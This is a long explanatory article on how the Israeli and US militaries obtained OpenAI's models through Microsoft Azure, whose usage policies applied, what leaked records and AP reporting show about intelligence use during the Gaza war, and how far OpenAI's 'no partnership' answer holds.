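# OpenAI's response to reports that the Israeli military used its models through Microsoft Azure

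## How the US military got OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and whose rules applied

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce answers, summaries and computer code. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, sells the same models through Azure, a cloud platform that rents computing, storage and AI services to businesses and governments, including militaries. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology, bought through Azure, had soared during the war in Gaza. OpenAI answered that it had no partnership with Israel's military and pointed to its published usage policies, which govern what customers may do with its products.

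The answer left open whether those rules apply to a military that buys the model from a reseller and signs no agreement with the developer. The same question had come up in the United States two years earlier, in 2023, when the Pentagon began trying OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned military use outright.

### Two ways to buy the same model

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and did so again in 2021. In January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft and confirmed Azure as the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's work. Customers could get the models through OpenAI's own API, which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its output, or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which provides the models to Azure customers under a contract with Microsoft.

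Microsoft can do this under a license from OpenAI. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said the license let it use OpenAI's intellectual property in its own products and that the two companies shared revenue with each other, so both gained when use of the models grew. That October, Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and said its rights to the models now ran through 2032. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its license, but that the license would no longer be exclusive and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share.

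A usage policy binds only those who have agreed to it, not everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), in force from August of that year, are a contract between OpenAI and its customers that includes the usage policies. Customers promise not to break the policies or let their end users break them, and OpenAI may cut off access for "repeated or material violations". So if a software firm builds an application on OpenAI's API and an army uses it, the firm is responsible to OpenAI for what the army does with it.

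The same chain could run through Microsoft only if Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provides for it. OpenAI's ordinary business terms forbid customers to resell access to their accounts. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service, so it must be working under a different agreement. The two companies' announcements about that agreement cover money, exclusivity, computing capacity and what happens if OpenAI declares that it has built artificial general intelligence, but not whether Microsoft has to hold its customers to OpenAI's usage policies. On that question, outsiders have had to rely on what the companies told reporters, usually after a military customer had become publicly known.

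### The Pentagon's tests under the ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among the activities it prohibited. Sarah Shoker, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and went on to lead its geopolitics team for about three years, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company had "a complete prohibition on military use" when she arrived.

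Microsoft opened the Azure OpenAI Service to American federal, state and local agencies in June 2023. The models did not yet run inside Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public bodies with strict security rules. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* explains that agencies kept their data and applications in Azure Government and sent only their queries over Microsoft's private network to the models in its commercial cloud. With this setup, an agency did not need an OpenAI account, and OpenAI had no obvious way to see who was sending which queries.

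One of the first users was the Defense Technical Information Center, the part of the Defense Department that gathers and shares military research. An official there confirmed that the center would experiment with the models through the new offering, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). Bloomberg published this seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban.

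The experiment would probably have violated the ban, because in 2023 the wording covered the military without qualification. There is some room for doubt, since OpenAI gave "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and a center that files research papers is far removed from combat.

The tests drew little notice until March 2026, when WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure OpenAI Service in 2023. The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure Before Military Policy Change* adds that OpenAI employees were unsure whether the company's restrictions covered use through Microsoft, and that they noticed Pentagon officials visiting the San Francisco offices. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and "is subject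 to Microsoft terms ..." According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, he did not give a date for the Pentagon's access but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. Microsoft has since advertised it as authorized for every US government classification level.

If Shaw's account is right, the Pentagon broke no rule in 2023, because the ban was a term in a contract it had never entered. That would not show whether OpenAI had agreed that the ban would not apply on Azure, or had simply not thought about it when it signed the license. The reported confusion among OpenAI's staff suggests, at least, that nobody had explained to them whether the ban applied there.

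### The January 2024 rewrite

OpenAI removed the ban in a general revision of its usage policies on January 10, 2024. It did not announce the change to the military clause. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* revealed the change and compared the old and new policies.

| | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
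| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" | No mention |

The new wording on weapons is, if anything, slightly broader, since it covers their use as well as their development. But OpenAI dropped the rule based on who the customer was and what business it was in, which had excluded armies. Under the new wording, an army is a customer like any other until it harms somebody or uses a weapon, and someone has to decide which of its tasks count as doing so.

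OpenAI gave two reasons for the rewrite. Its spokesman Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". In a later email he added that OpenAI wished to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the rewrite was meant to make those discussions possible. The second reason describes an understandable change of policy, which the first presents as merely an edit. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives only the first reason, recording an update that day "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." When The Intercept asked whether the new harm rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say. He did confirm that the military, like everyone else, could not use the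 technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property, and in a further statement that January he said "communications surveillance" was also prohibited.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a paper with OpenAI researchers in 2022 that flagged the risks of military use. She objected that OpenAI's new policy replaced a safety rule with something closer to a legal one. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a policy based on compliance with the law allows it. In her view, language models that are biased and invent facts would make military operations less precise and lead to more civilian deaths.

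Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that narrowing the ban to weapons let OpenAI support the command systems around a weapon while denying any part in the weapon itself. She called that separation disingenuous. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI made the change when AI was already being used for targeting in Gaza, and that it had not explained how it would enforce such vague wording.

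Suchman's objection is the most relevant of these to what followed. It would hold even for a model that never made a mistake, whereas Khlaaf's depends partly on how good the models are, and they have improved a great deal since early 2024. Summaries of intercepted calls, translations, maps and lists of names are not weapons, but an officer may need all of them before firing.

Both Suchman and Myers West also brought up Microsoft, a large defense contractor that resells OpenAI's software. For sales through Microsoft, OpenAI's policy rewrite mattered less than the headlines implied. It allowed OpenAI to deal with the Pentagon directly, which it later did. But on Microsoft's account of whose terms apply, it changed nothing for militaries buying through Azure, which had been able to get the models that way since the previous June.

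### The DALL-E pitch

Before the ban ended, Microsoft had pitched the Pentagon on uses well beyond research libraries. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee presented slides on what the Pentagon could do with OpenAI's tools at an "AI literacy" seminar that the US Space Force hosted in Los Angeles for Defense Department staff. Among the "common" federal uses was a proposal to generate images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, "to train battle management systems." This command software shows officers the state of a fight and helps them direct troops, artillery and air strikes. The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on a contractor's public website, and The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* brought them to wide notice in April 2024.

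The method is not in the slides, but it was probably a familiar one from computer vision, in which an image generator makes artificial training images. Software needs thousands of examples to learn to recognize a tank column or a landing strip from the air, and real images are scarce. Khlaaf doubted that artificial images would work, since models tend to get worse when trained on other models' output, and DALL-E at the time could not reliably draw a hand with the right number of fingers.

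Microsoft replied that it had pitched the idea but had not begun to carry it out, and that the slide showed "potential use cases". It did not explain why the slide had called them common. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeous, said the company had no part in the presentation, had sold no tools to the Defense Department and had no evidence that anyone had used its models in this way. She also repeated that OpenAI's policies prohibit using its tools to develop or use weapons. There is no reason to doubt these statements, though The Intercept noted that OpenAI also presented at the seminar.

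OpenAI cited its own usage policies as a reassurance, but Microsoft told the same reporters that Microsoft's policies, rather than OpenAI's, would apply if the Pentagon used DALL-E or any other OpenAI tool under a contract with Microsoft. Neither company addressed the contradiction. Even under OpenAI's rules, whether this use was allowed would have been debatable. Making training pictures injures nobody, but Suchman thought the distinction between that and warfare was "spurious" because the pictures would still help prepare for war.

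### Africa Command's purchase

By the autumn of 2024, US Africa Command, which has a combat mission and oversees American military operations across most of the continent, had sought approval to buy Azure services directly from Microsoft without considering other vendors. The purchase would go through the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* is based on the command's written justification, dated September 30. The exact price is blacked out, but the value was under $15 million. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the request.

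The command had to argue that only Microsoft could meet its needs to justify buying without competition. It named "OpenAI tools" among the unique features it considered essential, and warned that without Microsoft's AI services it would struggle to draw "actionable insights from vast amounts of data", which would slow its decisions and give it a poorer picture of events. The uses it listed were search, language processing, machine learning and data analytics.

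This is good evidence that a combatant command wanted OpenAI's models and got approval to buy a package containing them. It is weak evidence of anything more, because offices that want to avoid competitive bidding have a strong incentive to call a feature indispensable, and the paper does not show how much of the money went to OpenAI's models or how the command's analysts used them. Khlaaf was still alarmed, particularly by the command's confidence that the tools would improve accuracy.

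An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately reply. OpenAI did not say which guidelines applied to the command's use of its models. That same week, OpenAI had published an article on national security in which it called for "oversight, clear usage guidelines, and ethical standards" in government uses of AI.

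### What Microsoft's own terms barred

In 2024, Microsoft supplied the models under the customer's Azure subscription terms, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, which made no reference to OpenAI's policies. Customers had to register, pass vetting at Microsoft's "sole discretion", and declare every use they intended. They could not use the models for anything else. Microsoft therefore had a statement of each customer's purpose and could refuse access if it disliked that purpose.

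The detailed prohibitions are in Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, also from 2024. Microsoft forbade romantic chatbots, social scoring, inferring people's emotions from their faces, and facial recognition for American police departments. The words "military" and "weapon" do not appear in that version or in a second one from 2024, which added rules against removing labels from AI-generated content. Both versions date from after the Pentagon's first tests, so they are only indirect evidence of the 2023 terms.

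Some of Microsoft's general clauses could still restrict a military customer. Microsoft required "appropriate human oversight" wherever an application's decisions might physically injure someone or affect their human rights. It prohibited ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without their consent, a rule that almost any intelligence agency would struggle to follow if it were read literally. It also banned unlawful uses and activities that "significantly harm" people. But these clauses mostly set conditions on how a customer worked, while OpenAI's old ban excluded a whole field of activity. A targeting office that kept a human in charge of each decision would have violated OpenAI's ban, but could at least have argued that it complied with Microsoft's rules.

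In February 2025, Microsoft merged this code with others into a single code for all its enterprise AI services, which it revised in April. The code now bars customers from using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society." Read literally, this would exclude any military that intends to fight. Microsoft was selling to the Pentagon for classified work that year, so it evidently does not read the rule literally, but the code does not explain how military customers should interpret it.

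The code was also difficult to enforce. When Microsoft opened the service to government in 2023, it recommended that agencies apply to have the content filters modified and data logging switched off, so that no trace of their queries would remain in the commercial cloud. This is sensible advice for a customer with sensitive data. But once Microsoft approved such a request, it stored neither the prompts nor the answers, and it could judge whether the customer was following the code only from the registration form and whatever the customer chose to tell it.

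## What reporters found about the Israeli military's use

The Israeli military began buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, in August 2023, through Azure rather than from OpenAI. This was two months before the war in Gaza began and five months before OpenAI ended its ban on "military and warfare" uses. The purchase became public in January 2025, when reporters obtained records of it.

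### Two investigations

Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, shared the documents with The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Their stories, published on January 23, 2025, drew on commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of Azure's AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The military also bought speech-to-text and document analysis tools. Grim and Ahmed (2025) put translation and the Azure OpenAI Service together at almost 75 percent of usage in *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers*. The figures are consistent, as expected from reports based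 on the same leak.

On February 18, Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke of the Associated Press published *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*. They interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. They also reviewed internal Microsoft data and a document with the terms of a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's Defense Ministry. The contract began in 2021 and made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. It is unclear from either investigation whether the AP's data overlaps with the January leak, and if it does, the two investigations confirm each other less than they seem to.

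The AP and +972 Magazine both found Azure customers throughout the military. The AP counted at least 635 Azure subscriptions under the names of units, bases and code-named projects, including Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyzes communications. About two weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, someone at that unit's base asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because an outage could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems." +972 Magazine's list of Azure customers includes the military's lawyers and the air force's Ofek unit, which manages the database of potential targets for airstrikes.

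These records show who bought Azure services and what kinds, but not what the units did with GPT-4. About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which are not connected to the internet or public networks. +972 Magazine inferred that these systems were for combat or intelligence work rather than office work. That is a fair inference, since an army has less reason to isolate a payroll system than an intelligence archive. But the magazine acknowledged that the documents don't show whether GPT-4 ran on those systems. Its better evidence comes from two sources in Unit 8200, who confirmed that the Military Intelligence Directorate bought storage and AI services from Azure for intelligence gathering.

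### What the growth figures measure

The AP reported that the military's use of AI had grown nearly 200-fold. The leaked records showed increases of seven, 64 and 20 times. All four figures can be correct because they measure different things from different starting points.

| Increase | What grew | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 200 times | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI together | Before the week leading up to the October 7 attack | March 2024 |
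| 7 times | Monthly consumption of Azure AI services | The month before the war | October 2023 |
| 64 times | Monthly consumption of Azure AI services | The month before the war | March 2024 |
| 20 times | Consumption of GPT-4 | The pre-war period, after purchases began in August 2023 | The period since October 2023 |

The gap between 200 and 64 is the hardest to explain because both figures are for March 2024 and seem to cover much the same products. If both investigations had the same total for March, the AP's baseline must have been about a third of the one in the leaked records. That could happen if the AP's baseline covered a quiet period and the other covered a whole month. The two investigations might also have counted different products, or one might have measured money and the other volume. Neither gives enough detail to show which explanation is right.

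The 20-fold increase in GPT-4 use appears to be a comparison of two periods rather than a peak-month figure, so it does not mean that GPT-4 use grew more slowly than the rest. The baseline is also unusual because the military had had the model for about two months when the war began, and a customer's use of a new product can multiply many times when it moves from trying the product to working with it.

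None of these multiples gives the amount of use. To see why this matters, set consumption in the month before the war at 1 and attach two invented volumes to it:

| Month | Index | If 1 stands for 1,000 pages | If 1 stands for 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| October 2023 | 7 | 7,000 | 7 million |
| March 2024 | 64 | 64,000 | 64 million |

About 300 human translators, each translating ten pages per working day, could handle 64,000 pages a month. The military would need about 300,000 translators for 64 million pages. The index would be the same for either volume, and it is unclear from the published reports which is closer to the truth.

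The reports give some absolute numbers, but for other things. The AP found that the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, roughly 350 times the space needed for every book in the Library of Congress. +972 Magazine reported that the Defense Ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. The $133 million contract predates GPT-4. Grim and Ahmed could not determine the total value of the ministry's business with Microsoft, let alone how much of it was for OpenAI's models.

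The military's use of Microsoft's storage only doubled, while its use of AI services grew 64-fold. It already relied on the storage before the war but had probably made little use of the AI services, so a large multiple would have been easy to reach.

The timing also makes it hard to treat the growth in Azure AI use as a measure of the bombing. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the military had by its own count struck 15,000 targets in Gaza by November 10, 2023, more than double its total for the 51-day war in 2014. In October, the military's consumption of Azure AI was seven times its pre-war level. The far larger increases that both investigations found came the following March, after those targets had been struck.

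### From an intercepted call to a target

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems described to the AP much of the process that leads from an intercepted call to an airstrike, and other accounts describe the final steps. No reporter has followed a single call through the whole process, but it can be illustrated with an imaginary phone call in Arabic, in which one man gives another directions to a house.

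The military intercepts the call and, according to the officer, uses Azure to compile it with the texts, audio messages and other calls it gathers through mass surveillance. Microsoft supplies the storage and computing power this requires. The evidence does not mention an OpenAI model being used for this step, which does not require one.

Software then turns the speech into text. The leaked records list a speech-to-text tool separately from GPT-4 but do not identify the model inside it. The model could be Whisper, OpenAI's well-known speech-to-text model, whose faults the AP discussed at length. However, the AP's data shows only heavy use of "transcription and translation tools and OpenAI models", which does not establish that the military used Whisper for this step.

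Next, software translates the transcript from Arabic into Hebrew. Translation was the largest item in the leaked records and was also separate from GPT-4, so another Microsoft product probably did most of this work. GPT-4 can also translate, and a May 2024 article on Microsoft's website promoted OpenAI's tools to security and intelligence agencies partly for translating speech and text. But no source reports that an OpenAI model translated the intercepts.

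The officer can now search the text. He told the AP that he uses Azure to find terms and patterns in huge quantities of text, such as conversations between two people in a 50-page document, and that Azure can also find people giving each other directions. If the military used GPT-4, it was most likely for this kind of search. A keyword search would have trouble finding the directions in our imaginary call because people rarely say that they are giving directions, but a language model can recognize what they are doing. However, the officer mentioned only Azure, not GPT-4 or any other model.

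The military then cross-checks the results with its in-house targeting systems, for example to pinpoint the house. The checks also run the other way, from the targeting systems to the data on Azure. Two of these systems have become well known:

- Gospel, which the military launched in early 2021, suggests targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance. Gospel reportedly uses this material to produce the locations of militants, with estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill.
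- Lavender scores people on a scale up to 100 according to how likely they are to be militants. An officer who used it told the AP that the score draws on family ties and intercepted calls, among other things. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) summarized claims from anonymous intelligence officers that Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. They put its accuracy at 90 percent. If that means one listed person in ten was not a militant, the list contained about 3,700 such people.

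The Israeli military developed both Gospel and Lavender, and Gospel is older than GPT-4. Grim and Ahmed note that it is not known which companies' technology went into Lavender, and that the military scaled the program back in the months that followed. There is no evidence that either system contains an OpenAI model. The AP did find that the military compares material processed on Azure with the output of its own systems.

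Finally, people decide whether to strike. In September 2026, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet that, according to security officials, an intelligence officer must approve the target and then a commander in the Operations Directorate must approve the attack. But the officers whom Fortune quoted said that in Lavender's early use they spent only seconds on each name, mostly checking that the person was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that a source in that reporting described a further check, with the bombing still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". No one has reported that an OpenAI model was used in these approvals.

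An OpenAI model could plausibly have processed the call at three steps before the targeting systems: transcription, translation and search. Use at any of these steps would still be targeting-related, because what the software transcribes, translates or picks out may determine whose house a commander considers.

### The errors officers described

The AP's most detailed examples of error come from one anonymous intelligence officer, who said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software confused two meanings of an Arabic word that can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. It could have put people talking about payments on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and caught it.

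He also described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to several people's intelligence profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza, and the system had identified them as potential militants. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the error.

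He caught both errors, so neither is evidence that the system killed someone by mistake, but they help show how well the safeguards work. The Israeli military told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. In the "payment" case, a reviewer looked at the translation and at first let it through. The AP also reported that listening to the original audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step. That step is easy to skip when young officers are under pressure to find targets quickly, as this officer feared they were.

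The AP did not identify the software behind either error. The first could have come from almost any translation program, and the second may have resulted more from how the military assembled its profiles than from a language model.

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can make up text that nobody said, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. In a transcript of an intercepted call, this could be worse than a mistranslation, because an invented threat may seem plausible and an analyst would have to check the recording to discover the error. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School who was speaking for himself, asked the AP whether anyone should base such decisions on "things that the model could be making up". His question applies to any army that transcribes calls with Whisper, though there is no public evidence that Israel's did.

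People may also defer to an AI system when it is wrong. Tal Mimran, who spent ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. With AI systems, he said, the military was approving hundreds a week. He worried that some officers would be too lazy to investigate for themselves and others would be afraid to contradict the AI.

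The AP examined a November 2023 Israeli airstrike that hit Hoda Hijazi's car as she and her family fled the fighting in southern Lebanon. The strike killed her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. He thought that in this case AI had probably identified a residence, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that the car had left at some point. He said the mistake could have happened at any stage, including when the people in the target room made their decision. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI systems during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

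Nobody has publicly traced this strike, or any other, to an OpenAI model. The officer was reconstructing what probably happened, and by "AI" he meant whatever had flagged the house. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) collects newer reports, from August 2025, that Israeli military intelligence stored and analyzed intercepted calls on Azure and used them to plan attacks. Those reports strengthen the case that Microsoft's cloud played a part in targeting, but they don't show that GPT-4 did.

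### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military told the AP that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had reduced civilian casualties many times. It said its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, then examine them independently with senior officers, weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. It told the Washington Post that the better it could compile information, the more accurate the process became. It declined to answer the AP's detailed questions about its use of commercial AI from American companies.

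On September 11, 2026, the military rejected allegations made in *NAZA*, a documentary by the Israeli filmmakers Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that had premiered in Venice. The film, whose title is the military's shorthand for collateral damage, relies heavily on anonymous soldiers who describe how the military chose targets in Gaza. The military objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. Ben Kimon (2026) reported on October 1, in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, that the military had since denied letting AI select targets.

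Human approval matters, but it cannot correct every earlier error. An officer who reviews a target sees what the software has found and translated. Unless he goes back to the recordings, he will not see a mistranslation or an innocent explanation that the software left out. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues that when software generates targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. The military disputes this account of its approvals. Which side is right depends on how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one, but the military's public replies give no figures for either.

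A military official made a more specific objection to the film, telling i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the later ones. If so, they are poor witnesses to how commanders approve a strike. But transcription, translation and search probably happen in the first stage, so people who worked there are the most likely to know whether the military used OpenAI's models on intercepted calls.

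## What OpenAI said, and how far its answer holds

OpenAI answered the January 2025 investigation in one sentence. "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF," a spokesperson told +972 Magazine. The magazine also asked what the company knew about how the Israeli military used its products, but OpenAI did not answer.

The Associated Press paraphrased OpenAI's answer in February. It wrote that OpenAI "said it does not have a partnership with Israel's military" and, in the same sentence, that under its usage policies customers "should not use its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people." The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI brought up the policies or the reporters looked them up. OpenAI probably brought them up, since it had given journalists almost the same list in January 2024.

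The AP added that about a year earlier OpenAI had gone from barring military use to allowing "national security use cases that align with our mission." That phrase comes from an OpenAI spokesperson's comments to reporters about the January 2024 policy rewrite, not from the policy itself.

OpenAI still said more than Microsoft, which held the contract with Israel's Defense Ministry but declined to comment and did not answer the AP's detailed written questions.

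### "No partnership"

OpenAI's statement is probably true, since nobody has reported a contract between the company and the Israeli military. The news site Common Dreams was unclear about this when it summarized the AP's findings, writing that Israel buys models "from OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud platform." The AP and +972 Magazine both reported that the military bought them through Azure.

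OpenAI denied having a partnership with the Israeli military, but the investigations had not alleged one. The denial could be true even if the military used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI did not deny that the military used its models, that it earned money from the sales, or that it had known about them. It had given the same kind of answer about US Africa Command a few months earlier.

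+972 Magazine's March 2025 article *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* gives better evidence that OpenAI avoided working directly with the Israeli military. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Israeli military set up an intelligence team to explore military uses of the technology. Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for direct access to its language model and for permission to build the model into the unit's internal, offline system, but OpenAI refused both requests.

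The magazine does not give a date or a reason for the refusal, and OpenAI declined to comment on the story. If OpenAI refused while its ban on military use was in force, the ban may have been the reason. OpenAI may also have been unwilling to let any customer run its models offline, because that requires putting a copy on the customer's own machines, where OpenAI can neither monitor it nor switch it off.

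The refusal supports OpenAI's claim that it had no partnership, but it makes the company's silence about what it knew harder to excuse. If +972 Magazine is right, OpenAI had known for some time that Israeli military intelligence wanted its models. Despite OpenAI's refusal, the military was then able to buy GPT-4 from Microsoft. The leaked records do not show whether Unit 8200 was among the units that used it.

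### Rules for somebody else's customer

OpenAI's usage policies matter here only if they applied to the Israeli military. Under OpenAI's business terms from August 2023, the month the reported purchases began, a customer agrees to the policies "by signing up to use the Services," but the military signed up with Microsoft. Microsoft had said its own policies governed such sales to the Pentagon, and nothing public suggests that it treated Israel differently.

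OpenAI's standard contracts make business customers responsible for their end users. OpenAI could have asked the same of Microsoft, but the terms of their license on this point are not public. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of developers' policies by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found it unclear how such partnership agreements alter those policies.

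If OpenAI's policies did not bind Azure customers, its list of forbidden uses does not show what the Israeli military had agreed to. The military could have broken every rule on the list without breaching any contract with OpenAI. Only Microsoft's code of conduct would have applied, and Microsoft would have had to enforce it.

If the license did extend OpenAI's policies to Azure, the Israeli purchases were against the rules from the start, because OpenAI still banned "military and warfare" use in August 2023. In January 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told the business news site Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed even OpenAI's work with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software. If the ban might have covered defensive cybersecurity, it surely covered an army's wartime purchases. Yet there is no report that either company stopped them.

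The January 2024 rewrite also cannot explain how the Israeli military got GPT-4, because the military began buying it about five months earlier and kept buying it through the first three months of the war. Readers could easily conclude that the rewrite gave the military access, since both the AP and Common Dreams put OpenAI's denial next to it. Either the ban did not apply to Azure, in which case removing it changed nothing for the military, or it did apply and nobody enforced it.

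### Intercepted calls and the surveillance rule

A separate question is whether the reported use would have broken OpenAI's rules if they had applied. The policies in force when the AP published its investigation dated from January 29, 2025. OpenAI described that revision in its changelog as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws", and did not revise the policies again until October.

The intelligence officer the AP cited had described the military transcribing and translating intercepted calls on Azure. The rules the AP listed are hard to apply to this activity. A translated call is not a weapon, and whether translating it counts as harming someone depends on whether the use includes what the military does with the translation. If an officer orders a strike because of a translation, readers of the policy could disagree about whether the customer used the model to harm people or only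 to translate.

OpenAI's most relevant rule was its ban on "communications surveillance", which its spokesperson had mentioned to Verdict in January 2024. The AP's list doesn't include it. Because the AP paraphrased, it is unclear whether OpenAI or the reporters left it out.

The rule was still in force on February 21, three days after the AP's story, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), a report on accounts it had closed. The report described OpenAI's policies as prohibiting "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", including by governments that "seek to suppress personal freedoms and rights."

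Transcribing or translating calls intercepted by an intelligence agency is communications surveillance in the ordinary sense of the words, so using an OpenAI model to do it would violate this rule whether or not anyone could trace an airstrike to the model.

One case in OpenAI's report shows how broadly the company interpreted the rule that month. It had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators promoted a tool for monitoring social media. The operators claimed to have used it to send the Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its models, and the model mentioned most often in the code was Meta's.

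| | The accounts OpenAI banned | The reported Israeli use |
|---|---|---|
| Material monitored | Posts and comments on sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit | Private phone calls, texts and audio messages |
| Work done by OpenAI's models | Sales pitches, document analysis and debugging | Unknown, possibly transcription, translation or search |
| Route to the models | ChatGPT accounts with OpenAI | Azure, under a contract with Microsoft |
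| OpenAI's response | Closed the accounts | Said it had no partnership |

If helping to write and sell surveillance software breaks the rule, then processing the intercepted calls would seem to break it more plainly. But the comparison does not prove that OpenAI knowingly applied a double standard. OpenAI could investigate the Chinese accounts because they were on its own service, and it had no such access to the Israeli military's work on Azure.

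OpenAI might also say that it never meant the rule to cover intelligence work by friendly governments. In October 2024 it announced that it would consider cooperating with security agencies in the United States and "allied countries", as +972 Magazine noted, and such agencies routinely intercept communications. The February report is mostly about authoritarian regimes, but OpenAI wrote that the ban "includes" governments that suppress rights, which does not limit it to them. Even if the ban covered only those governments, someone would have to decide whether the Israeli military's surveillance suppresses people's rights.

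In a September paper on the military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) had already found that the tools apparently relied on systematic surveillance of everyone living in Gaza, and that the military had collected data in a way incompatible with international human rights law. Israel would presumably reply that intercepting calls is a normal and lawful part of fighting Hamas. OpenAI has not publicly said how its rule applies to the Israeli case.

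### How much OpenAI can fairly answer for

OpenAI has a good defense against the charge that it helped the Israeli military choose targets. It had no contract with the military, and it reportedly refused when Unit 8200 approached it directly. Microsoft ran the service and dealt with the customer, so OpenAI could probably see little or nothing of what the military typed. If any of the work took place on air-gapped systems, even Microsoft would have struggled to monitor it.

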